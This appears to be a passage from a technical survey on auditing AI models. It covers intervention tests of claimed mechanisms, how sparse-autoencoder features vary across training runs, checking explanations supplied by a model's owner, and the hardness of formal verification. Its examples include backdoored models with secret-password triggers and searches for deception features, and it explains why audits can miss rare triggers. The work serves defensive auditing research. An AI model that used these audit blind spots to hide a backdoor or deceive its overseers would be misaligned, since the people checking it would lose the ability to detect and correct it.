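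For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a good explanation from a bad one, but more are needed when the bad explanation rarely fails. In one experiment, a transformer ranked the numbers in a list, and the wrong explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest. This happens once in $\ell$ cases for a list of $\ell$ numbers, and detecting the fault reliably took about $2.5\ell$ interventions. In general, exposing an explanation that is wrong on a share $p$ of inputs takes a number of interventions proportional to $1/p$, however large the network is. Random interventions therefore miss a secret password, just as random prompts do.

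The new measure does not solve the problem of flexible maps. Méloux and colleagues built the maps for their systems by hand, and they acknowledge that someone could still make a map complicated enough to pass.

### Explanations that hold for some inputs

In practice, tests often give a score between chance and perfection, which is hard to interpret. An accuracy of 78% could mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is exactly right for most inputs and wrong for the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by connecting two inputs whenever swaps between them work in both directions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.

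The first test of this method used a GPT-2 model trained to compute "(P and Q) or R". At one place in the model, the activations matched the final answer with 78% accuracy. The match held for a group of inputs, and "P and Q" was false for most of them. When "P and Q" is false, the final answer is the same as R, so the activations probably stored R rather than the answer. Repeating the procedure revealed the other steps and showed that the model did not use the equivalent formula "(P or R) and (Q or R)".

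In a harder test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements about who filled which container and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs were connected. The hypothesis worked mainly when the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last, and failed when it was in the middle. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder to predict which new inputs belonged to the successful group. Accuracy was 98% among the inputs it selected.

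A high score within a group can still mean little. Li and colleagues tested a set of directions in Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to store the language spoken in a city. Accuracy was about 98% for swaps between two English-speaking cities and between two Spanish-speaking cities, but those swaps should change nothing, so the high scores show only that swapping did no damage. Most swaps that should have changed the language failed, and overall accuracy was 14.3%.

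Li and colleagues mostly tested explanations with a single variable, and their method needs a researcher to propose the explanation first. It also leaves the other inputs unexplained, which may be the ones an auditor cares about.

### What an auditor should ask for

Suppose a researcher claims that a model checks whether a prompt names a certain company, stores the answer, and inserts a security hole if the answer is yes. As evidence, the researcher reports that swaps of the stored answer have the predicted effect 97% of the time. These swaps do show that the researcher can control the behaviour through the chosen activations. To accept that the model itself works this way, an auditor should ask for more:

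- The score for the simplest map that works, and the scores for simpler and more complicated ones. The researcher should choose the kind of map before seeing the results.
- The scores of the same method on a copy of the model with random weights, and for other algorithms that would produce the same behaviour. If these are also close to 97%, the original score is not evidence for the claim.
- Tests on new prompts, with different wording, programming tasks and company names from those used to train the map. Results for swaps that should change the behaviour need to be separate from results for swaps that should not.
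- The effect of removing the chosen directions in ordinary runs. If the model still inserts the holes, it either does not need those directions or has a backup.
- The effect of disturbing the parts of the model that the explanation calls irrelevant.
- A description of the prompts on which the match fails.

The checks against the random copy and the rival algorithms should come first, because they require little more than repeating the original procedure. They also reveal the problem that the theorem describes, which more successful swaps would not.

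A failed match is also inconclusive. If a researcher uses a linear map and does not find the answer to the question about the company, the model may still store that answer non-linearly or in a layer the researcher did not test.

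## Feature dictionaries that differ from one training run to the next

A researcher has to propose an algorithm before testing whether a network matches it, but can train a sparse autoencoder without proposing one. Training the autoencoder on a model's activations produces a dictionary of thousands of features, which an auditor can search for one that seems to represent deception. But two autoencoders trained on the same activations can have fewer than half of their features in common, even when the only difference is the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights.

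### More features than neurons

Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents each feature as a direction in its space of activations and has more features than the space has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are almost at right angles. Features whose directions overlap interfere with one another, because a readout of one also picks up any others that are active at the same time. This interference is small if few features are active at once.

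A single dimension can hold two features. If the activation is $h = a - b$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recover $a$ and $b$ whenever at most one of them is active. According to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, these readouts recover nearly all the variation in the two features as they become rarer, while a linear readout never recovers more than half. When both features are active, they partly cancel. In an example from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.8, so $h$ is 0.2 and the readouts are 0.2 and 0.

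A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list $z$ of feature activations, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the directions of the active features:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $\sigma$ is a rule such as ReLU. Training minimises

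$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\bigr]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations.

### Two dictionaries for six points

Suppose the activations are the six corners of a regular hexagon, at angles of 0°, 60°, 120° and so on, each at distance 1 from the centre. Dictionary A has three features, which point to the corners at 0°, 120° and 240°. It needs one feature for each of these corners and two for each of the others. For example, the directions at 0° and 120° add up to the corner at 60°. Dictionary B has features at 60°, 180° and 300°, and needs two for each corner that A represents with one.

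Both dictionaries can reconstruct every point perfectly with the same average penalty, yet every feature in A is at least 60° away from every feature in B. A real encoder would only approximate the best coefficients, but rotating the encoder and decoder together by 60° would still leave the loss unchanged. Even if the model computes with the directions in A, the loss gives no reason to prefer A to B. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, because a dictionary of six features could give each corner its own feature at a lower penalty.

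Training can also get stuck at a poor dictionary. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the true features are two perpendicular directions. One unit of the autoencoder responds to both and reconstructs each as the same mixture of the two, while the other unit never responds. No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the error. The paper also shows that an autoencoder with more units than there are true features can reach practically zero error without recovering any of those features.

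### When the true features are the only solution

Mathematicians studied this problem, known as dictionary learning, long before anyone applied it to language models. Suppose that every activation combines at most $k$ of $m$ features, and that no two different combinations of this size produce the same activation. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that a suitable set of

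$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

samples then determines the features, apart from their order and scale. For 100 features with three active at a time, that is about 78 billion samples, though fewer are enough if they are random. If there are only as many features as dimensions, the number can be far smaller. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, give a bound proportional to $m^3/(m-k)^2$, which is about 106 in this example, provided the samples are well spread. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extend such guarantees to noisy data and to dictionaries that are larger than necessary.

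The features must be sparse, appear in varied combinations, and point in sufficiently different directions. The hexagon fails the second condition because adding the directions at 0° and 120° gives the same point as subtracting the direction at 240°.

A unique dictionary can still be hard to find. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proves that finding the dictionary that represents given data most sparsely is NP-hard, and that even coming within a large factor of the best sparsity is hard. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo, 2015) gives another proof of NP-hardness. Even with a known dictionary, finding the best combination of $k$ features for one activation is NP-hard in general, and a sparse autoencoder's encoder has to do this with one matrix multiplication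 and a simple rule. These are worst-case results, and efficient methods can find the right combination when the feature directions are different enough.

Cui and colleagues recently proved that even an optimal autoencoder with the right directions generally gets the features' values wrong, as in the example with 1 and 0.8. It recovers the features fully when they are so sparse that two are almost never active together, and the optimum is then also unique.

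In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) allow several features to be active together. They prove that the true features are identifiable, apart from possible splitting into finer ones, if each activation contains only a few features, each feature is strong enough when present, the features' directions are nearly at right angles, and no two features appear together too often. With $n$ features, the fraction of one feature's appearances in which any given other feature also appears must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$. They also give a training method that provably recovers the features under similar conditions. In simulations with 256 features, recovery collapsed as this fraction approached the predicted limit of about 6%. With 16,384 features, the limit would be 0.8%. Real concepts often exceed that limit, since almost any text about dogs is also about animals.

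Even if two training runs learn the same dictionary, their encoders can activate different features on the same input. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that this can happen for some dictionaries even when the encoders are equally accurate. They also proved that the dictionary and the feature activations are nearly unique if the reconstruction error is low, the features appear in varied combinations, and the features that the model uses together are distinct enough.

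Their experiments show that these conditions are hard to meet in practice. On artificial data, a more powerful encoder made the active features agree almost perfectly between runs. On the language model Pythia-160M, the same encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions tested but also the lowest agreement, with an active-feature overlap of 0.38, compared with 0.40 for standard TopK. Simply allowing negative feature activations raised the overlap to 0.63.

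### How much changes with the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired up the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45° or less). Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features, and two with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

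Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty had more overlap than TopK autoencoders. Features that appeared in only one run were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The most similar feature in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to fragments inside longer words.

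In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used 96 runs on GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears. They compared only decoder directions, so their figures are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose. The table covers dictionaries of 16,384 features. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Autoencoder | Features active at once | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
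|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens of training. These features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to spelling or punctuation. Removing them affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

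The individual unstable features changed between runs, but together they covered nearly the same part of the activation space each time. The same thing happens in the hexagon example, where A and B use different directions in the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 features almost every time, but a given feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that the explanation works in principle, but doesn't establish that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

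An auditor with only one dictionary can still estimate which features are unstable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes a stability score from six statistics of a single training run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the score ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a score based only on how often a feature is active.

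### Making dictionaries agree

One remedy is to replace the quick encoder with a small optimisation problem, solved for each activation, to decide which features are active. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond SAEs*. Across two language models and two vision models, matched features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. This was 17.6% above the average of six existing methods, but only 1.9% above the best of them. The method takes more computation, and Choi and colleagues did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

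*Aligned Training* (2026) improves agreement between training runs on Gemma 2 2B by tying each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction. It also reports that an earlier method appeared stable because every run had the same starting weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar doubt about a study that matched features across layers of Gemma 2 models, because all of its autoencoders used the same random seed. An auditor should check that runs were independent before treating their agreement as evidence.

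Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and trained briefly starting from those. The resulting dictionaries were more stable and explained about as much variance as before. But this method, like voting on circuits, could discard a rare feature that matters only to an auditor.

Agreement between runs also does not guarantee that the features are the ones the model uses, because a method could make the same mistake in every run. In the artificial tests of Choi and colleagues, however, methods with more consistent dictionaries generally recovered more of the true features, with a correlation of 0.90.

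### Comparisons with random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores mean that an autoencoder has found the right features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once and some far rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the features the autoencoders found were common.

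For real language models, where the true features are unknown, the researchers trained autoencoders with some parts frozen at or held close to random values. These scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders on how easily people or programs could describe the features (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

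The comparison does not show that trained dictionaries are random. One baseline let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8, which allows considerable learning in a space of thousands of dimensions. Shi and colleagues also cite a stricter test of controlling a circuit's behaviour, in which frozen dictionaries did markedly worse. But a plausible description and a good benchmark score are weak evidence that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from a GPT-2 with random weights could also get high scores for their descriptions, although few of those features reappeared in other runs.

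### Searching for deception

Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers verify claims such as "a model will never lie". Finding a feature and failing to find one have very different value for verifying such claims.

Suppose an auditor finds a feature that is active when a model gives false answers. The auditor can switch it off on new prompts, strengthen it on others, and compare the effects with those of equally large changes along random directions. If switching the feature off makes the answers honest and the random changes do not, the feature's direction affects the lying, even if no other training run finds that feature. As with circuits, other parts of the model may still be able to produce the same lies.

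A feature can also have the right direction but fail to activate. In a toy experiment that Shi and colleagues recount, 22 dictionary features closely matched true features in direction. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 never activated when the true feature was present, and in a degraded one up to 17 never did. An auditor who uses a deception feature to detect lies therefore has to check that it activates on known lies.

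If the auditor finds no feature for deception, the dictionary may lack one. Training more dictionaries helps if the feature was missing by chance. A feature that appears in a quarter of runs has a 75% chance of being absent from one dictionary but only about a 6% chance of being absent from ten. A feature that appears in 5% of runs still has a 60% chance of being absent from all ten. And if every run favours common features, as in the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, a feature that responds only to a secret password may be missing from all of them.

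The concept may also be spread over several features, lie along a curve instead of a single direction, or belong to the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out. Shi and colleagues cite a curve fitted for Gemma 2 9B on which the unexplained share of variance levels off at about 19%, however large the dictionary. A small share of variance can have a large effect on behaviour. In another experiment they describe, one component made up only 6% to 7% of the variance in a model's representations of concepts. Swapping this component between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped.

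Before an auditor treats a missing feature as evidence that a behaviour is absent, the dictionary should pass a test on behaviour known to be present. The auditor can collect prompts on which the model demonstrably lies and check whether any features distinguish them from prompts with honest answers. If none do, the dictionary cannot help rule out other lies. If some do, the auditor has evidence that the dictionary captures lies of that kind, but a hidden form of deception may use features that these prompts never activate.

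## Checking explanations supplied by the model's owner

An auditor who can see a model's activations can compute explanations independently, but outsiders usually depend on explanations from the model's owner, who may have reasons to mislead them. For example, a bank that rejects a loan applicant would rather give a reason the applicant cannot contest than one that reveals discrimination. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many decisions and explanations outsiders must collect to check whether the explanations fit the model. The number can be far too large even for a big group of customers who share everything they receive.

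### Comparing an explanation with other people's decisions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a local explanation as a region $R_x$ around an input $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ meant to match the model's decisions inside that region. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it rejects everyone with an income below 30,000 and debts above 10,000. The region contains all such people, and the rule is "reject".

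The applicant cannot test this claim alone, but other customers can help. If someone with an income of 25,000 and debts of 12,000 got a loan, the rule is wrong about that person. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model $f$ disagree:

$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'}\bigl(g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr)$$

The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$, such as 10%, and estimates what share of the explanations have a local loss at least that high.

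The auditor collects a random sample of customers, with the decision and explanation each received. The auditor tests the explanations of some customers and uses the rest of the sample as evidence. For each explanation under test, the auditor finds the other customers who fall inside its region and checks whether their decisions match the explanation's rule. If too few fall inside, the auditor skips that explanation.

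An explanation can pass this test and still mislead. Suppose a bank rejects everyone with a low income and also everyone from a certain postcode. It can truthfully tell a poor applicant from that postcode that they were rejected for their low income, even though a higher income would not have changed the decision.

### Why small regions defeat the test

The locality $\lambda$ of a set of explanations is the share of the population inside the smallest region. If a region holds one person in a million, the auditor needs a sample of about 3 million for a 95% chance that at least one person falls inside, and about 9 million for the same chance of at least five. To estimate a local loss of around 10% to within five percentage points, the auditor needs about 140 people inside the region, which requires a sample of about 140 million.

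An auditor who pools evidence from many regions may still be unable to tell how many explanations fail. Suppose every explanation at one bank is wrong for 10% of the people in its region, while at another bank half the explanations are perfect and half are wrong for 20%. If an explanation fails when it is wrong for more than 15%, none fail at the first bank and half fail at the second. But an auditor who sees one person per region finds disagreement 10% of the time at both banks. Two people per region are enough to tell these banks apart, because the model disagrees with the explanation for both people in 1% of regions at the first bank and 2% at the second.

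Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct cases that are much harder to distinguish. If the auditor wants errors of no more than 1%, the cases look identical until at least 24 sampled people fall into the same region. If the population is split evenly into a million regions, this takes about 7 million samples.

From this construction they derive a lower bound. For every auditor, there is a model and a set of explanations with locality $\lambda$ on which the auditor gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, if the sample contains no more than

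$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

people. Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants, and $\epsilon$ is the larger of two tolerances: $\epsilon_1$, the relative error allowed in the threshold, and $\epsilon_2$, the error allowed in the estimated share. They also prove an upper bound. Apart from constants and logarithms, their own procedure succeeds with about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

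samples. Both bounds grow almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$ when the tolerances are small, but they are far apart in particular cases. With a locality of one in a million, a threshold of 10% and tolerances of 1%, the upper bound exceeds $10^{14}$ samples. The theorems are therefore a better guide to how the cost grows than to how large it is.

Catching an owner who makes up every explanation takes far less data. Among 10,000 customers whose regions each hold one person in a million, one customer falls inside another's region in about 100 cases. If the bank approves about half of its applicants and invents its rules without regard to its decisions, about half of these cases will contradict the rule. But if it lies in only 1% of its explanations, about one of the 100 cases could expose a lie.

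### Which explanations have small regions

A region that limits every feature shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. With sixty independent, evenly spread features, a region that covers 80% of each feature's range holds about one input in a million. The bank's rule about income and debts avoids this problem because it limits only two features.

Gradient-based explanations also have this problem. They amount to a linear rule inside a small ball around the input $x$, and the ball restricts the value of every feature. The same is true of SmoothGrad and largely true of LIME, which samples inputs near $x$ and fits a linear model to the network's outputs, giving more weight to closer samples.

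Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that such regions must sometimes be tiny, even when the model is simple. In their example, all inputs lie on three nested spheres of almost equal size. The model outputs yes on the inner and outer spheres and no on the middle one. A linear rule has a flat boundary, which can follow the curved spheres only over a small patch. For an input on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the region, or the region holds at most $3^{1-d}$ of all inputs, where $d$ is the number of features. This bound is less than one in a million with 14 features and about one in $10^{47}$ with 100.

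The spheres are artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg did not measure locality on real data. For images, they argue from published examples, such as a SmoothGrad explanation that highlights particular pixels in one picture. They would not expect the linear rule it implies to work on almost any other natural image.

Anchors are rules that hold for a stated share of the inputs satisfying them. They are easier to audit in tables with few columns, because the method searches for rules that cover as many inputs as possible. For images, however, the method tests rules on unrealistic pictures made by superimposing one image on another, so hardly any real images fall inside a rule's region. SHAP does not fit the definition, because its scores come with neither a region nor a rule. This makes SHAP harder to audit, since the auditor has no definite local claim to compare with other people's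 decisions.

A dishonest owner can also choose small regions on purpose. In the extreme case, the region contains only the applicant, and the rule repeats the decision the applicant received. The rule's local loss is zero, but the applicant learns nothing new from it. An auditor should therefore ask the owner to state each region and how much of the population it covers.

### How much truthful explanations help

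*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries explanations can save in a more favourable setting, where the auditor chooses the inputs and the owner answers truthfully. The auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a certain feature, meaning that changing this feature alone sometimes changes the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature until one pair gets different decisions.

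A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that gets a different decision. For a linear model, a single one is enough to show which features the model uses. Suppose a lender approves applicants when $3a + 4b \geq 12$, where $a$ measures income and $b$ is a number derived from the postcode. For an applicant at (0, 0), the nearest approved point is (1.44, 1.92). The shortest route to approval changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the change in $b$ shows that the model uses postcode. If the model ignored postcode, the nearest approved point would differ only in income.

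In the worst case, anchors are useless to an auditor. An anchor without exceptions reveals the model's decision throughout a region in a single query. But if the region extends only away from the boundary between approval and rejection, the auditor learns nothing new about where the boundary is. Typical anchors did much better in experiments. On census data about income, anchors let the auditor estimate a linear model's weights more accurately with less than half as many queries.

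For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision. If the feature appears on the path, the auditor knows that the tree uses it. Otherwise, the auditor changes another feature to explore a new branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree, but the averages were much lower. The table covers the deepest tree that Yadav and colleagues trained on each dataset.

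| Data | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Across all ten trees, the paths reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 5 to 33. Every tree used the feature being tested, so these figures show how quickly the auditor finds sensitivity to it. The auditor has to explore the whole tree to show that it never uses a feature.

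### When the owner lies about the explanation

The saving from counterfactuals depends on the owner's honesty. In the lending example, a dishonest owner could return (4, 0) instead of (1.44, 1.92). The lender would approve an applicant at (4, 0), so checking that decision would not reveal the lie. But (4, 0) is 4 units from the original applicant, while the nearest approved point is 2.4 units away. The auditor would wrongly conclude that postcode has no effect.

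Yadav and colleagues suggest searching for closer counterfactuals by sampling. In this example, the lender would approve about one in seven random points within 4 units of the applicant, so about 20 queries give a 95% chance of exposing the lie. With 100 features and the same ratio between the two distances, only about one random point in 90 billion would expose it. The auditor can instead test postcode directly, which takes far fewer queries, by starting from (4, 0) and lowering the postcode number slightly. The decision changes back to rejection, which proves that postcode matters whether or not the explanation was honest.

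Even an honest owner may not know the nearest counterfactual. Günther and colleagues prove that a true nearest counterfactual is always informative, because every closer input must get the original decision. Practical search methods are not guaranteed to find the nearest one. Without that guarantee or a known limit on the model's complexity, a counterfactual reveals the decision at only one other point.

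Checking an anchor can also take more samples than testing the model without it. To confirm the anchor's stated accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the auditor needs up to about 18,000 samples. If changing only the suspect feature changes the model's output for 1% of input pairs, testing 300 random pairs is enough to find such a case with the same confidence. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without explanations when the owner is likely to lie.

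### What better access changes

The lower bound of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg applies to an auditor who receives a random sample. An auditor who can choose inputs does not have to wait for people to fall inside a region. In the earlier example, this auditor would need about 140 queries instead of 140 million samples, provided that they can generate realistic inputs in the region.

Anyone with an account can usually test a language model this way. If a developer claims that its model refuses every request for a certain kind of malware, an auditor can write hundreds of such requests instead of looking for them in ordinary traffic.

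Query access does not help if the owner answers the auditor's queries with a different model from the one that makes the real decisions. Yadav and colleagues point out that the auditor cannot detect this from the answers if all of them come from the substitute. They suggest that the owner give the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries. An auditor who has the weights can recompute the explanations and run tests that the owner cannot see or influence, but still has to establish that the model in use has the same weights.

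Cryptography offers a way to do this without revealing the weights. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) requires the owner to publish a commitment, which hides the weights but makes any later change to them detectable. With each decision, the owner sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that the owner computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

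LIME depends on random samples, and an owner could try many samples until one gives a convenient explanation. *ExpProof* prevents this by generating the samples from two random numbers, one the owner commits to in advance and one the customer supplies. On small neural networks, with the standard version of LIME, the owner needed at most 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer needed at most 0.12 seconds to check it. *ZKBoost* (2026) extends this kind of proof to training, so an owner can prove that a model came from running XGBoost on a committed dataset without revealing the model or the dataset.

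These proofs remove the need to trust the owner's computation, but they do not make the explanation more informative. A correctly computed LIME explanation may still fit the model badly, and a committed model may still discriminate.

### Legal duties to explain decisions

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems. It covers most of the systems listed in Annex III, including those used in employment, education and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art.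 72 — 94)*.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, this delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX. However, those sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it may be unclear how far people can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide one, according to Recital 171 (as reproduced by Springlex). An AlgoSoc opinion article argues that the right may have limited practical effect because data protection law already contains an equivalent.

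The same recital states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. But Article 86 gives them no right to query the model, inspect its weights or receive a proof. A rejected applicant can check whether the bank used the correct income figure, and can perhaps apply again with different details, but cannot confirm that the main elements the bank named determined the decision. Even an honest attribution may not show the applicant what would change the outcome. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) describes a related gap, in which most tools produce technical explanations while the law treats explanations as a means of accountability and human control.

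Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of customers cannot guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that such a guarantee requires an independent auditor with more access to the model. The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office request information and carry out on-site inspections for the systems it supervises, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the Office's exclusive authority does not extend to systems used by financial institutions under sectoral rules. A bank could attach a proof like those in *ExpProof* to its explanation, and an applicant's computer could check it in a fraction of a second, but the wording of Article 86 does not require one.

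## Claims that must hold for every possible input

An auditor who has a model's weights does not have to trust its owner, but may still be unable to prove that the model never does something, such as reveal a password, whatever the prompt. Verification software can prove such claims for small networks, just as it can prove that a few input features determine a single decision. If P ≠ NP, no method can settle such claims quickly for every network. For systems that can run any program, no method always succeeds, even with unlimited time.

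### A formula inside a network

Verifying a network means finding out whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is NP-hard because a network can encode a logical formula. But most networks also take values in between. An input of one half could count as partly true and partly false, and so satisfy contradictory conditions. Guy Katz and colleagues published a well-known proof for this case in 2017. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found that the proof was mistaken because the part of the network meant to reject values between 0 and 1 accepted all of them.

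Their repaired proof works even with one hidden layer. Each of the formula's $n$ variables becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and the network computes

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \sum_{C} \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(1 - \sum_{\ell \in C} \ell(x)\Bigr)$$

The second sum runs over the formula's conditions. In a condition $C$, the term $\ell(x)$ is $x_i$ for a plain variable and $1 - x_i$ for a negated one. Two ReLU neurons compute each absolute value.

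The first sum reaches its maximum of $n/2$ only when every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the second subtracts something whenever such an input breaks a condition. The output therefore reaches $n/2$ only if the formula has a solution. For the formula "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)", the solution (1, 0, 1) gives the maximum of 1.5. The input (1, 1, 1) breaks the last condition and gives 0.5. Setting all three inputs to one half breaks no condition but gives 0. If a method could quickly prove that such a network never reaches $n/2$ whenever that is true, it could also quickly prove that a formula has no solution.

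Restricting the weights or accepting an approximate answer does not make the problem easy. Sälzer and Lange show that it is still NP-hard when the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), approximating a network's largest output within any fixed factor is also NP-hard, and verification can be hard even with few inputs. Verification is easier when the network has few ReLU neurons. Each neuron is either on or off, and once these states are fixed the network is linear, so an algorithm can quickly find the worst input for those states. Twenty ReLUs have about a million combinations of states, and each additional ReLU doubles the number.

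The networks in these proofs have contrived weights, but adding a little randomness to the weights does not make verification easy, as Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. Small random changes do help the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation, by destroying the inputs on which it is slow, and theorists use this to explain its speed. Soltanalian's proof starts from formulas with $m$ conditions that either have a solution or have at least a tenth of their conditions broken by every assignment. This puts the network's largest output at least $m/60$ above or below the safety limit. Random noise of about 0.0005 in every weight changes the correct answer with a probability of at most $e^{-m/8}$, so the noisy network still encodes the formula. Soltanalian points out that the original network is still a worst case,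 and that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### Systems that can run any program

Some questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. The best-known example is whether a given program will ever stop, which is called the halting problem. Suppose someone had a program that always predicted this correctly. A programmer could then write a second program that gives the predictor its own code and does the opposite of what is predicted, running forever if the prediction is that it stops and stopping otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such predictor exists.

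No checker can determine, for every program, whether it ever prints a password. If we add an instruction that prints the password to the end of a program that never prints it, the new program prints the password exactly when the original one stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Rice's theorem extends this argument to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none has. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the halting argument to a checker for AI alignment.

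A small network can run any program if its output is repeatedly fed back as its next input, as can happen when a neural network controls a machine. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that four ReLU neurons per layer are enough. The network stores the program's memory in two numbers, with each bit written as a base-4 digit, either 1 or 3. The gap between these digits lets a continuous function read them.

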